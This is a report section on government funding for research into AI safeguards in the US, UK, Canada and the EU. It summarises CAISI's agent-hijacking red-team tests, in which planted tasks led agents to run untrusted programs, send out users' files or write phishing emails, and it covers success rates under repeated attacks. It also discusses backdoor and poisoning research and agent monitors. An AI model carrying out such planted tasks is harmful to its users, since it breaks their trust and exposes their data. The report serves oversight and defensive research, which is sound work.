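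However, very few people are good at attacking AI systems, and developers employ or hire most of them. A rule against suppliers with developers as clients might have left AISI with weaker attackers in 2024. Developers also often pay these companies to find flaws, so a supplier that missed them would lose its reputation with both AISI and developers. The 2025 contest gives this defence some support. Its sponsors paid for a paper that reported repeated failures in every model, including their own. Entrants attacked the models without knowing their names, and AISI staff were available to settle disputes.

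How much the conflict matters depends on what AISI buys. AISI's staff can check an attack by running it. Faculty's map of attacks and safeguards would be harder to check, because a missing entry could mean that a weakness doesn't exist, that Faculty overlooked it, or that Faculty preferred not to mention it. Advice about which threats deserve attention would also be harder to check. AISI can reduce the risk by buying attacks from companies with commercial ties while keeping the private tests and the final judgement with its own staff.

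Government contracts normally require suppliers to declare conflicts of interest, but the public notices don't show what AISI's suppliers declared or whether any had to keep their government and commercial teams separate. AISI could publish that information without revealing any attacks.

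## What has the United States funded, and through which agencies?

CAISI appears never to have run a grant programme for safeguards research, and NIST's list of the centre's duties doesn't include making grants. American researchers seeking public money for safeguards work mostly apply elsewhere, chiefly to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Defense Department.

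### A testing centre on $10 million a year

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, but set no minimum. It also told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending. Congress had used the same "up to $10 million" wording in March 2024, when it first funded the US AI Safety Institute.

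Some accounts confuse the two sums. Cummings (2026) wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that CAISI had received the whole $55 million, which is more than five times its actual funding.

Ten million dollars doesn't leave much for outsiders once CAISI has paid its own staff and bought computing power. Money isn't the only constraint, since NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI in fiscal 2025, according to its 2027 budget request. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership, which a grant programme needs in order to set priorities and stick to them for several years. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well, ABC News reported.

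For 2027, the administration asked Congress to add $16.1 million to CAISI's base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. (*NIST Budget Update*, a later presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives $28 million, apparently because it counts the whole increase in NIST's AI budget as CAISI's, including nearly $1 million for rising costs.) About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations, with the added aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

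| Use of the proposed increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for 34 new posts | $5.08 million |
| Research and development contracts | $2.96 million |
| Other services from outside government | $2.13 million |
| Communications and utilities | $1.92 million |
| Equipment | $1.83 million |
| Grants | $0.83 million |
| Everything else | $1.30 million |

Grants would get about 5% of the money, and the administration hasn't reserved any of that for safeguards. Even if CAISI spent all of it on safeguards, it could fund only about three projects the size of the largest Challenge Fund grants. The new posts include five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence, so the plan is mostly to hire more staff to test AI systems by attacking them.

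NIST proposed to judge the spending by how many reports CAISI publishes on leading models. The 2027 target was eight with the increase or four without it, but CAISI has stopped publishing these reports.

The bill that the House Science Committee backed in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The Associated Press put the budget of AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, at about $80 million, which is more than the bill would authorise but less than Obernolte proposed.

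### What CAISI gets without paying

CAISI obtains much of its access and expertise through agreements that are not known to involve payment. The US AI Safety Institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Officials later renegotiated the Biden-era agreements, and those that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 build on them, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said the company's joint work with CAISI would "assess safeguards" as well as test models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

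This exchange makes sense for both sides, since the company supplies a model and CAISI supplies testers. But it doesn't help a university team that wants to study the same safeguards.

In February 2024, NIST also formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help the new institute develop tests and guidance. Members joined through cooperative research and development agreements, under which federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. A university that joined could meet the institute's staff and influence its guidance, but it had to pay its researchers from other funds.

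CAISI and its parent agency also ask the public for advice. In January 2026 the government published a request for information on how to secure AI agents in its official journal, the Federal Register (2026). The request cites CAISI's research on agent hijacking and describes defences already in use, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. Companies with products to sell can easily afford to respond. A small research group isn't paid for its time, and it can't run a new experiment to answer a question that nobody has studied.

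### Testing a hijacked agent

The hijacking research cited in that notice is the clearest public example of how CAISI tests a safeguard. In January 2025, staff at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, attacked agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted hijacking better than most models in earlier tests.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the design, which started from AgentDojo, a free set of tests built by researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. Each test gives the agent an ordinary job, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes a malicious task planted in the data.

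The staff spent several days fixing faults in AgentDojo and adding more serious harms. In the new tests, the attacker tried, often successfully, to make the agent run an untrusted program on the user's computer, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or write a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed attacks aimed at this model. They worked with a random selection of the office jobs and measured success on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about how the victim uses the agent.

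A developer who tested only the published attacks could therefore have truthfully reported that its agent resisted the best of them 89% of the time, even though a skilled team could hijack the agent in four cases out of five. The same model had also looked like a clear improvement on its predecessor because it resisted the older attacks much better.

CAISI then tested repeated attacks on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had the same 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual rate was lower because the odds varied a great deal, and some attacks probably had almost no chance however often they were repeated. Repetition adds the most to attacks with a small but real chance of success. An attack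 that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts, so a developer shouldn't ignore it if the attacker can easily retry.

The average also doesn't show that some tasks are more harmful than others. The agent was much less likely to complete some tasks than others, but stealing a user's files once matters more than sending many harmless emails. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task's results separately, which would improve most safeguard tests.

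The experiment covered one model, which is now two years old. CAISI didn't report how long the red teamers took or what the attacks cost, so its 81% result can't be compared directly with AISI's seven hours or FAR.AI's dollar estimates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the agency has since found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. CAISI also receives the attack data from Gray Swan's contest.

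This test was cheap partly because other people had already built its components. ETH Zurich supplied the scenarios, and AISI supplied some of the attackers. CAISI connected the test to Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and published its own improvements in return. But a testing centre without a grant programme has to rely on others to fund new benchmarks like AgentDojo.

### NIST's larger AI budget

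NIST has more money for outside work than CAISI does, but public records show little of it going to safeguards. Its $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon supports joint research on testing AI in general. The results may help people who measure safeguards, though attacks aren't the main subject of the research.

According to Cummings, NIST also put $20 million into two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. One works on manufacturing and the other on critical infrastructure. NIST (2026) announced in August that the centres would carry out two projects for the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI. The infrastructure centre deals with cyber-attacks and might study how attackers hijack AI agents in a power company, for example, but that would be a by-product of a programme that mainly promotes the use of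 AI.

### The National Science Foundation

NSF started its AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, before either government had a safety institute. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million of awards, with support from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Researchers had to show how a system that learns could stay within safe limits, even in unfamiliar conditions. Many of the projects concerned robots, vehicles and other machines, and a few studied generative AI. Only a small part of the programme counts as safeguards research, because most of the work addressed accidents rather than attacks.

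NSF's more recent awards are more directly related to AI safeguards. In 2026 it gave Indiana University $1.18 million to study weaknesses in the open models that scientists use, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*). For example, if a hospital researcher downloads an open model and trains it further on patients' records, the model may leak the records by accident, contain a backdoor (a hidden function that an attacker can trigger), or follow injected instructions to send data to a third party.

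The Indiana team, led by Sagar Samtani, will first identify the open models that scientists use most and map their weaknesses. It will then build AI tools that help researchers judge the risks, choose safer models and generate repairs. Finally, it will test these tools with Jetstream2, an NSF cloud computing service that supports hundreds of federally funded projects, which gives the work a good chance of reaching users. The tools matter more than the initial map, which will age quickly because the most popular open models change every few months.

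NSF has made smaller awards on related problems. The University of California, Riverside, has a $500,000 award to study malicious functions that an attacker hides in a model during training, according to NSF's award data. Purdue University has $410,000 for research on the security of shared open models, including tracing how each model descends from earlier ones and detecting illicit modifications. NSF also gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 to decide which problems deserve attention, in an award titled *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*.

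All three university projects assume that the user is the victim and that the attacker has tampered with the model or the data it reads. AISI's open-weight challenge concerns the opposite case, in which a criminal user deliberately removes the safeguards. Purdue's tracing might reveal that kind of tampering but wouldn't prevent it. An American team working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning would find little in these awards to build on.

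The administration requested $4.0 billion for NSF for 2027, down from $8.75 billion, and NSF expected the share of proposals it funds to fall from 18% to 7%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The lower rate is about the same as that of AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants. The request still included $655 million for AI, which is about 24 times what the administration wanted for CAISI and roughly 100 times the size of the Challenge Fund.

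### Defence research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, was paying people to fool image-recognition systems years before chatbots became popular. It has since moved on to language models, awarding $1.8 million to researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University for benchmarks of how reliably the models behave and how well they withstand attacks, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. The project also covers accuracy and how models handle new situations.

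Another $1.8 million project began in May 2024, with the aim of protecting the Defense Department's most critical AI models and helping turn the results into commercial products. Manne (2024) reported in *UB faculty part of partnership to accelerate AI security* that four University at Buffalo researchers would take part. In 2025, DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a team that can attack the AI in battlefield systems such as drones. SABER's results may be valuable to soldiers, but a drone's vision system has little in common with a chatbot's refusal training.

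The Pentagon has also tried crowdsourced red teaming. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models for use in military medicine. They used the models to summarise clinical notes and answer medical questions, and reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Most were medical experts rather than professional attackers, so they could recognise dangerous advice, which few hackers can. But the exercise doesn't show how long the models would withstand attacks from people like Gray Swan's contestants.

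| Recipient | Funder | Sum | Date | Main threat | Are language models in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana University | NSF | $1.18 million | 2026 | Leaks, backdoors and prompt injection in open models | Yes |
| University of California, Riverside | NSF | $500,000 | June 2025 to May 2028 | Malicious functions hidden during training | Covers several types of model |
| Purdue University | NSF | $410,000 | 2026–27 funds | Tampering with shared open models | Covers open models in general |
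| National Academy of Sciences | NSF | $250,000 | September 2025 to August 2026 | AI security in general | Covers AI in general |
| Maryland and New York University | DARPA | $1.8 million | Undated announcement | Unreliable behaviour and attacks | Yes |
| Buffalo and partners | Defense Department | $1.8 million | Announced May 2024 | Attacks on military AI | Unclear |

These six awards come to $5.9 million, a little less than the Challenge Fund's whole budget at recent exchange rates. They are examples rather than a total, because neither NSF nor the Pentagon reports safeguards research as a separate category. DARPA's larger programmes would add to the sum, and classified work could add much more.

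### Promises from the White House

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a research programme with CAISI and NSF on adversarial robustness (how well AI withstands deliberate attacks), control of AI systems, and how those systems work internally. The plan did not specify a budget or deadline for the programme.

It is unclear whether the programme ever began. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan in January 2026 to prepare for new laws, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). When the full committee reviewed the 2027 science budget in July, its briefing paper described several results of the plan but no robustness programme. This is weak evidence that the programme hadn't begun, since the paper didn't cover DARPA's budget. The same paper does record that Congress provided $150 million in 2025 to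 prepare scientific data for use by AI.

The safety accord that President Trump signed with leading AI companies in September 2026 isn't known to have brought any research funding either. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration hadn't explained how it would check on them, ABC News reported. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. This could create a lot of paid work for red-teaming firms, but the AI companies will be paying for it and will probably decide how much of it becomes public.

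Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no announced research budget. The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Two bills may do more for outside researchers, though neither would fund salaries for people to look for flaws in AI systems. The House Science Committee approved both on the day it backed the CAISI bill. One would give academics permanent access to shared computing power, and the other would have NIST run a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems.

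### Separate testers and funders

If AISI's staff can't measure a safeguard, they can write a contract for a better test or add the problem to a grant programme's priorities. A CAISI tester who wants to know why some hijacking attacks still fail after 25 attempts has to study the question in-house or hope that an academic, who may not know it exists, proposes it to NSF.

The American arrangement protects researchers from interference by CAISI, the testing body. A professor with an NSF grant can publish an embarrassing result about CAISI's methods without its permission. CAISI staff also have no role in shaping the grant proposal, whereas AISI's research sponsors helped shape proposals to the Challenge Fund.

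NSF also discloses much more about its grants than AISI does. The public record of the Riverside award lists its number, lead researcher, amount, and start and end dates. AISI hasn't even published the names of its Challenge Fund winners.

American researchers have less protection from politicians. An executive order of August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants, and in April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees NSF and approves its major awards. A team studying whether safeguards treat some users unfairly might find American reviewers no more receptive than British ones.

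The Riverside project is also too slow to help a tester with a model due for release next month, because it runs until 2028. The British can hire contractors such as Pattern Labs in that situation. CAISI could do the same if Congress approved the $3 million for research contracts in the 2027 request. For urgent work, those contracts would probably help CAISI more than a grant programme of its own.

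For slower work, the joint programme in the AI Action Plan looks better than copying AISI. CAISI could publish the questions its tests leave open, and NSF's reviewers could choose the projects without giving CAISI a vote. Researchers would learn what the testers need while staying independent of them. Trying this would require few new resources, since NSF already has the reviewers and CAISI has the questions.

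## What have other British agencies and allied governments funded?

Outside AISI, three British programmes together have about £117 million for research on secure or trustworthy AI, more than 20 times the Challenge Fund's budget. Some of this pays for work on attacks, but very little pays for work on people misusing chatbots. Canada funds a few small projects on jailbreaks and tampering. The European Union buys tests of leading models to enforce a law, which affects what the tests must prove.

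### A laboratory with GCHQ as a partner

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership between the British government, universities and companies. It began with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). The main partners are the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that connects start-ups with government. The public bodies involved include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*.

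The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the lab's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI". For example, a hostile state could use a chatbot to write malicious software (a risk from AI) or tamper with a model that a hospital is about to download (a risk to AI). LASR lists three areas of interest: hidden risks in ready-made models and the software around them, attacks on AI agents, and the security of the computers and networks that AI runs on.

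This is close to AISI's second challenge, attacks by third parties, and to the American awards at Indiana and Purdue. It has much less to do with the first challenge, in which the user is the attacker. It is unclear how the partners divided the £8.2 million or how much of it they spent on language models. Because GCHQ is involved, some of the findings may never become public.

### What "safeguarded" means at ARIA

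The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery those systems control. Verifying a system here means proving mathematically that it will behave as required. Despite its name, the programme isn't mainly about refusals, monitors or jailbreaks.

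For example, engineers might want an AI system to control batteries on an electricity network. They first write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the network responds to each action, including what they are unsure about. They then write a specification, such as a rule that the network's frequency must almost always stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The AI produces a controller and a "proof certificate", an argument that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A separate program checks the argument, so the engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

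Much of the research so far is on the languages that people and AI systems would use to write these models, specifications and proofs. ARIA has funded at least 18 theory projects, seven of which have ended. Some are far from any application to chatbots, such as a University College London project called *Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams for Categories of Probabilistic Processes*. Others are more applied, including an Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents.

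A misuse safeguard is hard to specify in this way because nobody has a formula for "don't help a criminal", whereas engineers can measure a network's frequency. The same paragraph about viruses might help a student revise or help an attacker, depending on who reads it and what else they know. A world model would have to include the chatbot's users and what they might do with its answers.

Unlike red teaming, which covers only the attacks a team tries, a proof can cover every input in the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Proof could therefore be a strong defence where the rule is simple and precise, such as a ban on an agent sending files outside a company. Imperial's Mica system enforces roughly this kind of rule, but it uses firmware rather than proofs about the agent.

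ARIA's open funding call for Safeguarded AI is for cybersecurity. If AI agents could prove that important software lacks certain flaws, a criminal with a jailbroken model would find fewer ways to break into it. AISI would call this societal resilience, because it doesn't make the model's safeguards harder to defeat.

### Agents that deal with strangers

ARIA's other large programme, Scaling Trust, is closer to safeguards research. It has nearly £50 million for technology that lets AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf, according to its *Funded projects* page. For example, a company's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent without knowing whether the supplier is honest or whether somebody has hijacked its agent.

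The first group of grants covers seven projects on tools and two on theory. A team at Edinburgh is working on the security of the rules by which agents communicate. Other teams are building sealed environments for agents to run in, or hiding watermarks in robots' movements. One theory team is investigating whether confidentiality can be part of an AI system's design, and the other is studying models that give a checkable proof with each answer. Confidentiality matters a good deal for agent hijacking, because attacks aimed at causing leaks had the highest overall success rate in Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

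ARIA also plans a competition, the Arena, in which the tools and agents will face open-ended tasks while under attack. Gray Swan's contest mostly measured how existing models failed, whereas the Arena could show whether new defences work if ARIA attracts skilled attackers and publishes the failures. ARIA awards grants every quarter, so it can add a project if the competition exposes a gap.

Scaling Trust wouldn't cover most of AISI's needs. A secure connection between two agents doesn't stop either owner from asking for help with a crime, and criminals who run their own open-weight models can decline to use ARIA's tools.

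### Canada pays, and CIFAR chooses

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's arrangement is somewhere between the British and American ones. It opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the government's new AI strategy promised it another C$50 million in June 2026. The new money is for technical research, work on emerging risks and "transparent" evaluations of models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*.

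The institute has two research streams, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. In the first stream, the government chooses the projects and runs them with the National Research Council, the federal research agency. The government had started 13 of these projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks. In the second, researchers propose their own projects to CIFAR, a Canadian research charity.

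Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the institute's original budget, to run an independent programme. By comparison, about 5% of the American centre's proposed 2027 increase would go to grants. CIFAR's independence also protects researchers from pressure an AISI sponsor might exert, while the government-directed stream still lets officials get their own questions answered.

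Independent researchers may not choose to study what testers need. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects worth about C$4.1 million in total, five of which have some connection with attacks or misuse safeguards. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes four of them. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the fifth, Jiang's, which CIFAR funded through the AISI-led Alignment Project.

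| Team | First-year award | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier Gidel (Mila and Université de Montréal) | C$100,000 | Can software find weaknesses in language models more efficiently? |
| Ebrahim Bagheri (Toronto), Jian Tang (Mila, HEC Montréal and McGill) and Benjamin Fung (Mila and McGill) | C$100,000 | How can developers detect and limit tampering with the stores of facts that AI systems use? |
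| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | C$165,000 | How can testers measure jailbreaks and other failures that are too rare for ordinary tests? |
| Yoshua Bengio (Mila and Université de Montréal) | C$100,000 | Can better explanations of a model's reasoning lead to a monitor for AI agents? |
| Mijung Park (British Columbia) | C$100,000 | Can developers remove the effects of problematic training data, such as sexual images and private information? |

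The first three are the clearest cases and total C$365,000, or about 9% of the money. Bengio's monitor may belong under control research, because it is meant to make agents' behaviour safer in general, and Park's project is partly about privacy. Including these two brings the total to C$565,000, or about 14%. Each C$100,000 grant is worth a little over £50,000, the smallest amount the Challenge Fund offered.

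### What the Canadian projects could add

Gidel's team plans to adapt attacks on image-recognition systems into an automated attack on language models. This could fill a gap in testing, because attacks that adapt to a model's responses were too expensive for FAR.AI's leaderboard. A cheaper method would also help criminals, so the team would have to consider how much of it to publish.

Bagheri's team is studying knowledge graphs, databases of linked facts that search engines and chatbots can consult. Someone who plants a false fact in one may cause errors in every system that relies on it. This resembles data poisoning, except that the operator could remove the false fact without retraining the model.

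Jiang's question is about how to measure rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who sends 10,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance would take about three million requests. One method engineers use to study rare accidents is to divide the path to a failure into stages. If three stages each occur once in 100 times, given that the previous one has happened, a tester can estimate each rate with a few thousand trials and multiply the three rates to get one in a million.

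For safeguards, such an estimate applies only to the kind of requests the tester sampled, and attackers don't pick requests at random. A universal jailbreak can make a one-in-a-million failure happen most of the time. The method would therefore be most useful for comparing models that face the same attacks, or for detecting whether an update has made a model slightly less safe.

CIFAR's first-round grants were for one year from about June 2025, so some results may appear soon. The announcements describe only what the teams hoped to do.

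CIFAR's second round moved further from technical safeguards. CIFAR (2025) invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, with up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, lists eight winning projects, none of which studies jailbreaks or poisoning. One, at the University of Waterloo, has "red-team safeguards" in its title, but the phrase refers to AI that spots and counters biased information during public consultations. As with ARIA's programme, "safeguards" has a different meaning here than at AISI.

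Canada has also funded work that British ministers might have ruled out. One of CIFAR's two larger projects, which it calls Solution Networks, is about bias against people who speak minority dialects. If the 2025 figures cover only the ten one-year grants and the two networks, the networks together received about C$1.4 million, nearly four times as much as the three projects most clearly about attacks.

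### Canadian grants outside the institute

Canada's National Research Council funded work on protecting AI models from attacks before the country had a safety institute. It gave one company C$300,000 between 2020 and 2022 to develop protection against backdoor poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model, according to the council's *Design and Development of Functionality to Protect AI Data and Models*. The award was larger than any of the five CIFAR awards, and the work ended before ChatGPT was released.

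A Montreal company later received C$75,000 to build a platform that tests AI models for weaknesses, according to National Research Council Canada's *Adversarial testing technology and reliability enhancement for Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The agreement ran from July 2024 to March 2025. Both payments came from a scheme that helps companies develop products, so the public benefit depends largely on whether anyone buys those products. York University has received C$137,500 for a more academic project on making machine-learning systems robust and able to meet security rules, according to National Research Council Canada's *An empirical framework for robust machine learning systems*.

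These are small sums, but anyone can look them up, because Canada's public database gives the title, amount and dates of each agreement.

### Six lots for the European Union

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with testing these models. The work was split into six lots, five for different types of risk and one for software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents.

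The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* first gave the total as €9.08 million. By July it had risen to €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the notice on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro. The budgets for the first four lots come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and may have changed before the Commission signed the contracts.

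| Lot | Risk or product | Early budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber-attacks | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
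| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI | About €2.3 million, shared with lot 6 | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Tools for testing agents | See lot 5 | Unclear |

Lots 1 and 2 are the closest to misuse safeguards and make up about 42% of the original total. Much of that money will go on finding out what models can do, since a contractor needs to know both whether a model could help to make a weapon and whether an attacker can get that help past the safeguards to judge how dangerous the model is.

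FAR.AI's consortium will spend three years producing threat models and benchmarks, attacking leading models, and briefing the Commission on new developments, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red teaming for lot 4. In lot 5, Technopolis, a research consultancy, will build risk models and a toolkit for checking compliance by the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

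The budget is small for so much work. If lot 1 kept its original budget, six organisations will share €600,000 a year, or roughly £520,000. AISI paid Pattern Labs alone the equivalent of about £613,000 a year under a nine-month contract. The AI Office will probably have to save its most expensive tests for the few models that concern it most.

Lot 1 went to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and was its second big government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier may give governments on both sides of the Atlantic more consistent tests, but it may also give them the same blind spots.

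### Tests that may end in a fine

When AISI or CAISI finds a jailbreak in a voluntary test, the company can fix it without anyone agreeing on exactly how serious it was. The AI Office has to be prepared for a company to dispute its findings. In a recruitment notice, the EU AI Office (2026) lists powers to demand information, order corrective action and impose fines. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the tender notice, adds that the Commission can ask a company to restrict a model's availability.

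A company that faces a fine will question the evidence. It may ask why seven hours to find a jailbreak is too short, whether its competitors took the same test, and whether another red team would have got the same result. AISI can give useful advice without settling these questions, but a regulator needs to settle them to justify a fine.

The Commission's tender requires contractors to hold workshops to describe how each type of harm could happen and set thresholds for it. They must also write a standard procedure for assessing risk and a template for reporting the results, and build tests that stay private to the Commission, like the unpublished part of AgentHarm. AISI's principles leave the standard to the developer, but the AI Office wants to set it itself.

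Standard procedures don't suit red teaming very well, because good attackers change their methods when something fails. Two teams with the same instructions may get very different results. The AI Office has partly allowed for this by ordering red teaming and uplift studies as needed, outside the regular tests. It could also ask a second team to reproduce a serious jailbreak before acting on it, which would cost more but make the finding much harder for a company to dismiss.

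Legal powers may also change how companies behave. A developer can show AISI an unfinished safeguard and ask for help, whereas showing it to a regulator could create evidence for a future case. But a company can't end a regulator's investigation by withdrawing, as it could with a voluntary agreement. The two approaches could work well together if AISI finds weaknesses early and the EU ensures companies don't ignore them.

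The AI Office will need in-house expertise to judge its contractors' work. About 40 of its 140 staff deal with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. After news about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, a member of the European Parliament had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office has safety staff.

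The Commission is using the tender to buy tests and advice. The tender doesn't offer grants for researchers to investigate safeguards of their own choosing, so work on a better monitor or a new unlearning method would need other funding.

### What the international network shares

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The Canadian minister's 2025 briefing lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

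The network's members share work more than funding. Canada and Australia led a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, which the network published in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led tests of models in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The network also released joint test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

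Testing in several languages is a good use of a network. A developer may have done most of its refusal training in English, so a safeguard that works in English could fail in Telugu. An institute without Telugu speakers might never find out, or might mistake a poor translation for a safe answer. But these tests may not show whether a safeguard withstands a determined attacker, because the Canadian account doesn't establish how far they included deliberate attacks.

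It is unclear whether Singapore, Japan, South Korea or India pays outside researchers to study jailbreaks, poisoning or safeguards. Taking part in joint tests doesn't show whether a government also funds research at home. Australia and Canada have helped to fund the Alignment Project, but that money is for alignment research.

The network is not known to have created a pooled fund for safeguards. The clearest gain from cooperation on safeguards came from British and American work on agent hijacking, which didn't require a formal network of ten members.

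Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. They agreed to share information on risks and testing methods, cooperate on standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They did not announce a research fund.

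For sensitive reports, the two governments plan to use the channels of Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. This would let an institute share a working universal jailbreak that it can't publish but its allies may need to know about. But Five Eyes excludes six of the ten network members, including the EU, the only one whose plans for testing under a binding law appear in the table below.

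The sums in the table are for whole programmes, most of which also fund work unrelated to safeguards.

| Country or group | Instrument | Sum | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | LASR, a research partnership | £8.2 million at launch | Attacks on AI systems, and hostile uses of AI |
| Britain | ARIA grants, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Failures and flaws in critical systems |
| Britain | ARIA grants and competition, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Dishonest or compromised agents |
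| Canada | Research grants through CIFAR | C$27 million, including C$365,000 to C$565,000 for attacks and safeguards by March 2026 | Mostly social harms and unreliable AI |
| Canada | National Research Council awards to two companies and York University | C$512,500 | Poisoning, deceptive inputs and other weaknesses |
| European Union | Testing contracts in six lots | €9.33 million as advertised | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation and sociotechnical risks |
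| Singapore, Britain and other network members | Joint tests in several languages | Unclear | Models that behave less safely in some languages |
| Australia and Canada | Joint research agenda | Unclear | AI-generated content, such as deepfakes |

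## Did the money follow what the institutes needed to test?

AISI asked outsiders for roughly the research it said it needed, and its contracts and contests supplied attacks and tests that its staff could use. Its grants matched those needs less clearly. Few of the published awards concern safeguards, AISI is known to have spent very little on outside research into open-weight models, and its largest grant programme was for alignment rather than safeguards.

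A funding programme can fail in several ways. The institute may leave its own needs out of the call for proposals, or pick projects that don't fit the call. The money may arrive long after the threat emerges. Or the research may succeed without anyone using it to test a model. These failures need different remedies, since a better call for proposals won't help if nobody at the institute reads the results.

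### From stated needs to awards

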